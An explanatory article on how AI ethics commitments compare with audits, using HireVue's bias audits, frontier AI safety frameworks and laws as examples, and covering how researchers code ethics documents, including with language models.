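# AI ethics commitments compared with audited practice

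## What are AI ethics commitments and audits, and how can they differ?

AI ethics commitments are public statements in which organisations that build or use artificial intelligence say how they will behave. A company may promise that its hiring software will treat applicants fairly, or that its staff will test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. AI audits examine what those organisations and their systems do. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes an audit as a systematic check of a system against the claims people make for it or the standards they hold it to, and adds that an audit only produces information, which somebody else has to act on. Promises are hard to compare with audits because the two often concern different things, even at the same company.

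HireVue, a Utah company that sells interview software to employers, is a useful example because it has published so much. An applicant records answers to set questions on a webcam, or plays short games, and the software scores the applicant on qualities such as communication or adaptability. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes three stages in scoring an interview: one program turns speech into text, a language model turns the text into numbers, and another model, trained on human experts' ratings, turns the numbers into a score.

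### What HireVue has published

One heading in HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* (2019) reads "We design to promote diversity and fairness." This is a **principle**, a general value that an organisation says it holds. It would be hard to show that HireVue has failed to meet it, because HireVue does not specify there which groups it means, how it would measure fairness, or how large a difference between groups would be too large.

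An AI ethics **commitment** is a public statement that an organisation will do, or refrain from doing, something. HireVue, for example, states that it tests all of its algorithms before use to confirm that they do their job and give unbiased results. An outsider with access to the company could check most of this by picking an algorithm, asking for its test and confirming that the test took place before the algorithm was used, though "unbiased" still needs a definition. HireVue also promises to monitor its algorithms in use "to the fullest extent possible", but it would be difficult to catch the company breaking that promise.

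The company then sets out a procedure in which its staff train a model, check whether it puts any protected group at a disadvantage, remove the inputs that cause the disadvantage, then train and test again. The most exact account of the check is *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy HireVue engaged that year. According to the report, HireVue compares the pass rates of groups. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.75, or 0.93. HireVue looks for ratios above 0.8, following the **four-fifths rule**, a US rule of thumb that treats a lower figure as a sign of possible discrimination. It also tests for statistical significance, to see whether chance could explain the difference. If a model fails both tests, HireVue does not release it. If the evidence is mixed, HireVue advises employers not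 to use the model to reject people.

The last example is a **result**. Pfizer, a drug company that has used HireVue's assessments, posted DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023) on its website. DCI, a human resources consultancy, looked at applicants whom the software had sorted into a top, middle or bottom tier in 2021 and 2022, and counted how many in each demographic group placed above the bottom tier. It then calculated the **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. On communication, with about 29,000 applicants, the ratio was 0.98 for women, 0.91 for Black applicants and 0.87 for Asian applicants. Most of the other ratios were also above 0.8, but a few were lower, including 0.75 for Black men on "safety and compliance orientation" and 0.79 for Hispanic men on "relationship building".

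Whether HireVue kept its commitment depends on what "unbiased" means, and the company's own release rule does not settle the question. As ORCAA describes it, the rule compares groups within a single category, such as gender or race, whereas the 0.75 ratio compares Black men with white women. That table included only 106 Black men, spread over an unknown number of employers. The rule also requires statistical significance, which DCI did not report and which nobody can calculate from the combined figures. HireVue fell short if the standard is equal pass rates, but if the standard is a ratio of at least 0.8, its record is mostly good, with a handful of doubtful results.

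### What auditors examine

ORCAA and DCI both use the word "audit" for very different work. A **process audit** checks whether promised procedures, such as reviews and sign-offs, exist and whether staff follow them. An **outcome audit** measures what a system produces or does to people when it is in use.

ORCAA's work was mostly a process audit. Its consultants interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. They sorted the concerns they heard into a grid, reviewed HireVue's documents on testing, and listed things to fix. They concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They also disclosed that HireVue had chosen the use case, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, although ORCAA had encouraged it to choose a challenging one. ORCAA accepted HireVue's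 word on which fixes were complete and did not check them. In a guide for corporate buyers, HireVue answers whether anyone has independently audited it for bias by quoting ORCAA's conclusion as one about "Hirevue assessments", and does not mention in that answer that the audit covered a single use case.

DCI's count of who landed in which tier is an outcome audit, but the line between outcome and process audits is not always this clear. Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, publishes group-by-group test results under the name of an outside auditor, BABL AI. According to Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, though, Eightfold ran the tests itself. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) describes the auditor's task as giving an opinion on the company's assertions about the tests, in the absence of generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. An earlier BABL AI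 report on Eightfold (2023) listed its goals as judging the company's testing procedures and making reasonably sure that its statements contained no material errors. So the published results describe outcomes, but the auditor did something closer to a process audit. Readers need to know who ran the tests to judge how far they can rely on the results.

A **disclosure score** rates what an organisation has published about its conduct. Readers can easily mistake it for an audit because it also ends in a grade. Someone scoring HireVue this way would presumably give the same credit for its principles, explainability statement and posted audits whether the ratio for Black men was 0.75 or 1.00.

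### From statement to outcome

An organisation makes a statement, the statement requires a procedure, and the procedure is supposed to change what happens to people. Gaps can occur at more than one point in this sequence, and HireVue's record has an example of each kind.

**A commitment may have no procedure for testing it.** In its 2019 principles, HireVue aims at equal opportunity regardless of gender, ethnicity, age or disability, but the tests it describes cover only age, gender and ethnicity. ORCAA gives an understandable reason for this: employers often do not collect disability data from applicants, so HireVue does not have it. HireVue did have an advocacy group check its interview questions for wording that might cause difficulty for neuro-atypical applicants. That review was useful, but it did not measure applicants' scores.

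**The procedure may exist but fail to produce the promised result.** HireVue used to send video answers with very little content, about 5% of the total, to a human reviewer. It introduced this step out of concern that the algorithm might treat some groups unfairly when they gave thin answers. An analysis during the ORCAA audit found that the step affected ethnic groups at different rates, because minority applicants more often gave very short replies such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score short replies, and the gap in referral rates closed. ORCAA does not report whether these applicants did better or worse with the algorithm than with a human reviewer.

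**There may be no public evidence to settle a dispute.** In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the software company Intuit and had applied for a promotion there. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that Intuit put D.K. through a HireVue video interview, refused her request for human captioning, and turned her down with the advice to "practice active listening". The complaint argues that speech recognition works badly for deaf speakers, which would lead to low scores. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment, and Intuit also denied the claims.

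The published evidence neither supports nor rules out the allegations, because it does not show how HireVue scores deaf or Native American applicants, the two groups in dispute. HireVue tells buyers that its transcription software gets fewer than 10% of English words wrong on average. The ACLU cites a study of several speech-recognition systems that got about half the words from deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers wrong. Both figures could be true, since a small group has little effect on an average, but neither measures how HireVue scores deaf applicants. DCI's audit has no figures on disability, which the New York rules do not require, and its rows for Native American applicants are empty because DCI left out any group that made up less than 2% of an employer's sample.

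### Developers and deployers

HireVue is a **developer** (a "provider" in European Union law), an organisation that builds an AI system. Pfizer and Intuit are **deployers**, organisations that use the system on customers, patients, citizens or, in this case, applicants. A developer's promise may not bind a deployer, or vice versa, partly for legal reasons and partly because each controls a different part of the outcome.

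HireVue tests its models, but it notes in its guide for buyers that the employer sets every score threshold and pass mark. Those choices can change the impact ratio a great deal. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women take the same assessment. An employer with a low pass mark might pass 68 men and 65 women, a ratio of 0.96, while one with a high pass mark might pass 20 men and 14 women, a ratio of 0.70. The developer could have kept its promise to test the model in both cases. It therefore matters that the audit on Pfizer's website covers only the cut-off Pfizer uses, while DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) covers two.

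The Pfizer audit also doesn't isolate Pfizer's own applicants. DCI calculated the ratios for each of several employers and then took their geometric average. With two employers, a ratio of 0.70 at one and 1.00 at the other would appear as 0.84, which is above the threshold. Monitoring after the sale has a similar weakness, because HireVue can only check for group differences while the tool is in use if the employer provides demographic data.

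HireVue holds that employers carry the main legal duties and that applicants who want to challenge a decision should go to the employer. US courts have not fully accepted this division. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, a developer of hiring software. The ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right. Lawyers quoted by HR Dive warn that employers can also be liable for a tool that somebody else built. Some deployers publish results while conceding as little as possible. The accounting firm PwC, in its *Independent bias audit* (2026), posts its figures but reserves the right to argue that the New York law does not apply to its tool.

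### How promises turned into legal duties

HireVue wrote its principles while many other organisations were doing the same. From 2016 onwards, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups issued statements of principle for AI, and by 2019 Jobin and colleagues had collected 84 of them for a review. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed an early coalition, the Partnership on AI, whose members promise to try to uphold its tenets. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) identified 24 companies with serious in-house AI expertise that had signed up to principles in some form. Nineteen had written their own, and all nineteen sets included fairness or freedom from bias.

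Critics soon suspected companies of **ethics washing**, a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. De Laat takes one definition from Bietti, the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour", and from Wagner the further charge that companies use ethics to weaken or avoid regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) uses the term for cases where ethics serves a company's reputation and does not constrain its decisions. Together, these accounts describe a motive, to improve reputation or avoid regulation, and conduct that does not match the company's ethical language. An audit can test the conduct but can show little about the motive, and a company that breaks a promise through incompetence is not necessarily ethics washing.

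In 2023 and 2024, attention moved to the most capable general-purpose models, and the promises became more specific. Leading US developers made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. At the Bletchley summit in Britain that November, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. At a summit in Seoul the next month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to publish **safety frameworks**, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

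Legislators have since begun to make some of this compulsory. New York City had already begun requiring bias audits of hiring tools in 2023. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York State has passed a similar law. Illinois enacted a law that goes further in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028 at the earliest.

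The Illinois audits will be process audits. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors are to confirm that companies comply with their own standards for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Auditing the process makes sense here because measuring the outcome would mean waiting for a catastrophe. But each developer writes the framework it is audited against, so a company that delivers most of an ambitious framework could fail while one with a modest framework passes every year.

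## How do researchers turn ethics documents into data?

A reader can compare HireVue's promises with its audits one by one, but comparing hundreds of organisations requires turning their statements into numbers. Researchers usually do this through **content analysis**, in which they collect documents, divide them into units, assign the units to categories under written rules, and count the results. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) used this method to produce some of the most widely cited figures in the field. Of the 84 ethics documents they reviewed, 73 mention transparency, 68 mention justice or fairness, and 47 mention privacy. Other teams used different documents and categories, and some found privacy near the top and transparency lower down.

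### Choosing the documents

There was no central register of AI ethics guidelines, so Jobin and colleagues built their own list. They started with four web pages that collect links to such documents and found 27 eligible ones after removing duplicates. They then ran six Google searches, using phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", in a private browser window to keep their search history from affecting the results. The first 30 results of each search yielded 10 more guidelines, plus 3 that they found through articles. They also checked results 31 to 200 of each search, another 1,020 links, and found 15 more documents. Following up references added 17, and watching for new publications until 23 April 2019 added the last 12.

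To be included, a document had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek and issued by an institution. Its title or description had to refer to AI or something closely related, and it had to express a moral preference for some course of action. This last condition was broad enough that the 84 documents include a US government research plan and a long report on malicious uses of AI, as well as Google's principles.

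The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country appears on its own. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Seeking wider coverage, the researchers merged two public inventories, one of which grew out of 27 statements gathered for *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018). They then searched the web for more documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Even so, 58 of the 200 came from the United States, 11 from China, one from India and one from all of Africa. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that searching for "guidelines" is part of the problem. They cite a count of 17 African Union member states with data protection and privacy laws, which such a search would tend to miss.

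Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, limited his sample to 22 major guidelines. He excluded documents more than five years old, most purely national documents, and most company policies, but included those of companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose principles were well known from the media. Two organisations supply more than a quarter of the sample. Four of the documents are annual reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, and two are versions of the same document from the engineering association IEEE.

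Corrêa and colleagues object to choosing documents by their popularity, and they are right for a study of global consensus. A sample of famous guidelines is still reasonable for studying what influential organisations say. Similarly, De Laat's sample of 24 companies suits a study of firms with in-house AI expertise, but not a study of what governments think.

### Document, passage or word

The unit is the piece of text that a researcher categorises or counts. Jobin and colleagues categorised passages but counted documents, so a document with one or more passages on transparency counts once towards that topic. This stops a long report from dominating the results, but it also gives a passing mention the same weight as a chapter.

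A longer ethics document has more chances to mention any given topic. In Hagendorff's sample, the longer IEEE document has 108,092 words and covers 18 of the 22 issues on his list, while OpenAI's charter has 441 words and covers 4. Microsoft's principles are only 75 words long. Length does not fully explain coverage, though, since the Beijing AI Principles cover 13 issues in 766 words.

Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, but he had to make an exception for guidelines so short that they contain only brief mentions. This sets a lower standard for a list of keywords than for a report, which is hard to avoid when a sample includes both.

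Counting words is quicker and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it works badly when a word has several meanings. A count of "fair" would include "fair competition", which Corrêa and colleagues put in a different category from fairness to people.

### Writing the codebook

A **codebook** contains the written rules that readers or software use to assign categories to passages of text. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of how language models classify political events, treats these rules as a measuring instrument made up of definitions and boundaries between categories, and the boundaries tend to take the most work.

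Suppose a researcher defines a fairness commitment as a statement that an organisation will do something to detect or prevent unequal treatment of groups. HireVue's promise to test its algorithms clearly qualifies. Its heading about designing for diversity and fairness is harder to classify, because readers might disagree about whether designing counts as an action. The codebook could settle this by listing the heading as an example to exclude. It would also need a rule for hedged promises, such as HireVue's promise about monitoring.

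Researchers can write the categories before they read the documents or develop them as they read. Jobin and colleagues mostly did the latter. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, creating 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these codes into 13 categories, using the ethics literature as a guide. They merged two of the categories into others, leaving 11.

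Corrêa and colleagues began with a list of principles from earlier reviews and revised it as they went. They kept a category if documents cited it more than ten times and they couldn't merge it into another without redefining that other category. This left 17, including labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, very few of the guidelines included truthfulness or children's rights. The team could find this only because it gave each one its own category. Jobin and colleagues' table has no row for either, so it can't show whether they were rare in 2019.

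### Coding twice

If only one person codes the documents, nobody can tell whether the results reflect the text or that person's reading of it. The usual remedy is for at least two people to code the same passages separately and then measure their **inter-coder agreement**, which is how often they chose the same category. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

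κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each answered "yes" or "no" at random, at their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two invented examples show what the correction does. In both, two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one mentions fairness.

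| | Both yes | Both no | Only coder A says yes | Only coder B says yes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed passages | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Nearly all yes | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

With the mixed passages, each coder says yes 50 times. By chance, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the passages and no to another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), which is 0.6.

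In the other example, each coder says yes 95 times and no five times, and they never say no to the same passage. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance even though the coders agree on 90% of the passages.

Two coders can both report that 95% of passages mention fairness yet disagree about which passages leave it out. A study that needs only the percentage may be fine, but a study of those passages would be worthless. Publishing the full table of agreements along with kappa is safest, especially in AI ethics, where some categories are close to universal. If both coders say yes to everything, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 1, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

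Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice when there are more than two coders, when some coders skip some passages, or when the categories have an order. On a scale of weak, moderate and strong commitments, alpha can count confusing weak with strong as a bigger error than confusing weak with moderate. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Switching to alpha would not help in the "nearly all yes" example, where it is also about −0.05.

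*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used alpha because three people recoded texts from published studies. Language models coded the same texts. The three people did not discuss difficult passages, because they might have agreed on interpretations that were not in the codebook and that the models did not have access to. In most projects the coders do talk, and it is important to calculate agreement before they start. They can then settle each disagreement by discussion or hand it to another person, and add a rule to the codebook if the same problem recurs.

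The big reviews of AI ethics fall short of this standard. Jobin and colleagues had two researchers group the codes and check the categories for consistency, but one person did the initial tagging. Their methods section gives no kappa or alpha, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,180 codes a second person would have found. Corrêa and colleagues divided the documents among team members, then one person reviewed everything and the team discussed uncertain cases. That should make the coding consistent, but it doesn't show that a different reviewer would have made the same decisions. A large error seems unlikely for a count as high as 73 out of 84, but small differences in rank are much less reliable.

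### How the choices change the ranking

The table below shows the share of documents that mention each of four popular principles. The figures for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) come from the summary by Corrêa and colleagues.

| Review | Documents | Categories | Transparency | Fairness | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 56% |
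| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 | 73% | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Transparency comes first in one review and last of the four in the others. Privacy does the opposite, or nearly so.

This is partly because the categories have different contents. Jobin and colleagues put explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency. Hagendorff counted transparency in 16 guidelines and explainability separately in 10. If he had merged them, the total would have been between 16 and 22, depending on how many guidelines mention both, and transparency could have kept its rank or moved into first place.

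The two reviews also differed in what they counted as privacy. Jobin and colleagues filed consent under freedom and autonomy. Fjeld and colleagues grouped 47 specific principles into eight broad themes, and *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) describes the privacy theme as including consent, the right to erasure and control over the use of data. A document that discusses consent without using the word "privacy" could therefore count towards privacy in Fjeld's review but not in Jobin's. This probably explains some of the gap between 56% and 97%, but the samples also differ, and the published percentages don't show how much each difference contributes.

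How often a principle appears also depends on the mix of organisations in the sample. Gogoll and colleagues report a finding by Zeng and colleagues that privacy comes up most in government documents, less in academic ones and least in corporate ones. Suppose that 90% of government documents and 50% of corporate ones mention privacy. The overall share would be 80% in a sample of 30 government and 10 corporate documents, but 60% in a sample of 10 government and 30 corporate ones, without any organisation changing its views.

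The cut-off date for collecting documents can also affect which principle ranks first. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014, when transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The early rankings are less certain because 129 of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, which leaves few for any other year.

In all three reviews in the table, more than half of the documents mention each of these four principles. This finding held across quite different methods. I would not rely on the exact order.

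### Using software to code

Reading even 200 documents is slow, so researchers who want to study thousands need software. The simplest tool is a word list. A researcher chooses terms for each category, such as "bias" and "discrimination" for fairness, and a program counts them. To check the list, people categorise a random sample of passages by hand without seeing the program's results. The researcher then calculates precision, the share of flagged passages that belong in the category, and recall, the share of passages in the category that the program found. A short list often has good precision but poor recall, because organisations can discuss fairness in words that are not on the list.

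A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, without starting from set categories, and a researcher then reads and names the groups. One group might contain "data", "consent" and "personal", and the researcher might call it privacy. The name is an interpretation, so people need to read passages that score highly on the topic and compare the results with hand coding. Running the model again with a different number of topics also helps, since a group that disappears was probably not very reliable.

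Language models can apply a codebook much as a person does. The researcher supplies the rules and a passage, and the model returns a category, often with a supporting quotation. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests of this method on ethics principles. It covers 40,079 files in which programmers give instructions to AI coding agents. These files are not corporate promises, but classifying them is a similar task. The model decides which of the eight principles in Australia's AI ethics framework, if any, a section of text concerns.

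Two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, read every section. A file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged any part of it. To check the results, three of the researchers coded 1,055 files by hand. Two of them coded the same 93 files separately (kappa 0.81) and used their disagreements to add borderline examples to the models' instructions. On the other 962 files, reserved for testing, kappa between the models and the human coders was 0.73 with the original instructions and 0.85 with the new ones.

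The original kappa of 0.73 was much too high because Gao and colleagues had deliberately oversampled files that the models flagged, so that they would have enough to examine. They checked 336 of the 2,681 files that both models had flagged, but only 381 of the 35,607 that neither had. Each ethics-related file they found in the unflagged group therefore represented about 93 in the full collection. After they weighted the sample to match the collection, kappa for the original instructions fell to 0.39 and recall fell from 86% to 35%, so the models had been missing about two-thirds of the relevant files. The new instructions did much better, with a weighted kappa of 0.80.

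To test the choice of principle separately, two researchers coded 120 examples with a kappa of 0.72, then refined the instructions again. The final version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.87 for deciding whether a file was ethics-related and 0.89 for choosing the principle. Scores for individual principles ranged from 0.96 for accountability to 0.68 for human-centred values. These scores may be too high, because the researchers drew the examples from the models' own labels and so could not count principles that both models had missed.

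Gao and colleagues report that 39.4% of the files contain ethics-related statements. Their final method had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.89, so false alarms and missed files nearly cancel out, and the true figure would be about 38%. Requiring both models to flag a file would have raised precision to 0.92 but lowered recall to 0.68. By the same arithmetic, they would then have reported about 28%, more than ten percentage points lower.

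Good agreement with human coders also doesn't guarantee that a category means what readers expect. When Gao and colleagues read 93 of the files on fairness closely, they found instructions about translation and access for disabled users, but none about bias or discrimination. Both fit the Australian definition, which covers inclusion and accessibility as well as discrimination. But someone who saw only the percentage for "fairness" would probably think the files addressed bias or discrimination.

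Other recent tests give further reasons for caution. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) tested ChatGPT with the codebook of the Comparative Agendas Project, which political scientists use to classify policy in many countries. That codebook comes with a large body of human-coded material that serves as an answer key. AI ethics has no standard this settled, because each of the big reviews used its own categories.

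Some researchers compare models with each other, which is cheaper. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three language models coded 756 student responses and a fourth settled their disagreements. The models agreed well, but the paper points out that this shows the coding is reliable, not that it matches human judgment. Models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

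Results also depend on whose labels the models are compared with. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond when users push them, six models matched the author's labels for how conversations developed, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. The chatbots' manner was harder to label. Four of the six models passed a test against three other people's original labels, but none passed after the author had ruled on the disagreements. Reporting only one of these comparisons could make the same models look excellent or inadequate.

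Many studies leave out information readers need to judge this. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) notes that several evaluations do not report how the human coders trained, how they resolved disagreements, or how well they agreed with each other before the comparison. It also warns that scores from carefully prepared tests may not carry over to everyday use. If two coders agree on a category with a kappa of only 0.5, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.8 may just be reproducing that person's habits.

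Researchers also can't rely on models to find the unreliable codes in a codebook. *Conduct Under Pressure* asked three models to predict which of 17 codes two readers would apply most consistently. The models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.28 with the readers' actual agreement, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few codes. People still had to code the same passages to find where they disagreed.

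## What can a published principle reveal about practice?

Careful coding of documents establishes what an organisation wrote, but finding out what it did takes other evidence. Documents are still a good place to start because organisations choose the wording, date it and put their names to it. A published commitment is therefore reliable evidence on a few points that a test of the system can't cover.

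### What a document can prove

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a safety framework since September 2023. In the first version, it wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic made this promise without access to the company.

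Documents also show whom an organisation was addressing. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, and describes it as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks and criticises changes in companies' safety policies. If that description is right, a researcher who coded only the main framework would overestimate what Anthropic has promised in a form that California can enforce.

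Some documents name the people responsible. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, and the board approves changes to the policy. Other developers are less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers, notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. When a document names someone, an auditor knows whom to interview and has records to ask for, but can't tell from the name whether that person has ever refused to approve a model.

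A document can't show whether staff followed a procedure, whether the procedure worked, or whether the company would have acted differently without it. Admissions of failure are a partial exception. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days past the three-month interval it had set itself, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company has little reason to invent such failings, so admissions of them are more believable than claims of success, although the list may be incomplete. Anthropic also extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed testing. Someone who counted only missed deadlines could mistake the longer interval for better compliance.

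### De Laat's 24 companies

De Laat's 2021 study of 24 companies was an early attempt to examine practice as well as promises. All 19 companies that had written their own principles included fairness, so counting mentions could not show which ones took it seriously. De Laat therefore searched the web for what each company had done to apply its principles, such as setting up committees, training staff or writing software.

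Seven of the 24 had published nothing on the subject. Eight had set up an ethics committee or something similar, two had made their teams more diverse, and the other fourteen had announced no concrete changes to how they governed AI. Twelve had produced training material, software tools or both.

Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the others. IBM had released a toolkit with a choice of fairness measures and about ten techniques for reducing bias by adjusting the training data, the model or its predictions. Google's What-If tool let a developer change one detail of a case, such as a loan applicant's income, and see how the prediction changed. Staff at the three companies had also proposed standard forms for documenting datasets, models and AI services.

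De Laat then asked whether all this was "mere" ethics washing, which he defined as activity that produces nothing of value and is intended to prevent regulation. He concluded that it was not, for these three companies. They had produced real tools, mostly open-source software that anyone could inspect and use. Their efforts had not held off regulation either, since from mid-2018 all three publicly accepted that some was coming.

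Some critics objected that software tools turn ethical disputes into technical problems and distract people from asking whether a system should exist. De Laat replied that the tools can help the debate. A developer who has to choose among several fairness measures can see that fairness has more than one meaning, and other people can then challenge the choice.

This is a good answer to the charge as de Laat defines it, but under his definition a single useful tool is enough to refute the charge. A company could release excellent fairness software and never run it on its own products. De Laat had only what the companies chose to publish, which described rules and procedures but not results. He says he cannot tell whether their products became more responsible or whether they stopped any project on ethical grounds. He learned about decisions inside Google only from public disputes, such as the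 company's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 after an argument over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

De Laat also cites evidence that good tools may not help the people they are meant for. In one study, engineers mostly used explanation software to check their own models, so the people affected by the models' decisions got no explanations. In another, most of the data scientists who tried such tools did not properly understand them.

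De Laat's study is now mainly of historical interest. He left out OpenAI because it had only just started selling products, and Google has since dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, one of the promises he recorded.

### What 2,972 companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers far more companies in less depth. The sample spans eleven sectors, from banking to energy, and favours large employers and companies with a high market value. The researchers gathered each company's public documents, including annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on responsible AI. A language model then used these documents to fill in a questionnaire about each company.

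The researchers told the model to enter an answer only where the evidence was explicit, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field. They spot-checked at least 10% of the sample and invited the companies to correct or add to their entries. The description of the method gives no error rate for the model. This omission matters because Gao and colleagues found that models could miss about two-thirds of the relevant files with instructions that looked adequate at first.

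The table shows some of the results. An impact assessment is a study of the harm a system might do, and a human-oversight policy is meant to ensure that a person supervises the system.

| What the company reports having | Share of all 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Any AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% |
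| A human-oversight policy | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |

The 7% figure is easy to misquote because the report's page of key statistics lists it under the words "Of the companies that do", which suggests 7% of the companies with any impact assessment, or about 60. The detailed chapters show that it is 7% of the whole sample, or about 210 companies.

The report also gives two figures, 13% and 28.7%, for the share of companies that say they follow a formal AI governance framework. The 13% figure must be right, because most sectors are below 15% and the highest is only 34.4%. The 28.7% figure may be a copying error, since the same percentage of the 836 companies with an impact assessment report a human-oversight policy.

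The most important limit of the data is that companies may have policies they do not report. The 87.6% of companies without a reported human-oversight policy include those that state they have none and those that do not mention the subject. A company in the second group might have a strict policy in an internal manual. Under the model's instructions, a company that described its oversight vaguely would also count as not reporting any. Even if every company that reports a policy has one, the true share of companies with a policy could be anywhere from 12.4% to nearly all.

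Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", but their report isn't always consistent with this. In the foreword, a UNESCO official says the data confirm "the stark reality of the current governance gap", but they confirm only a gap in disclosure. A gap in governance is plausible, but establishing it would require asking companies for the missing policies and assessments. It would also be a mistake to infer good governance from disclosure, since a company that reports an assessment may have done it badly.

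About 60% of companies worth $50 billion or more report an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Large companies are probably more likely to have a strategy, but they also publish more documents and employ more people to write them, so these figures may overstate the difference.

The data are better evidence of what companies choose to tell the public than of what they do. The shares in the table imply that at least 31% of all companies reported an AI strategy but no human-oversight policy. These companies discussed their AI plans publicly, so general secrecy about AI can't explain the omission. Some may have had no policy, and others may have had one but thought investors would not be interested in it.

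### Google's pledge on weapons

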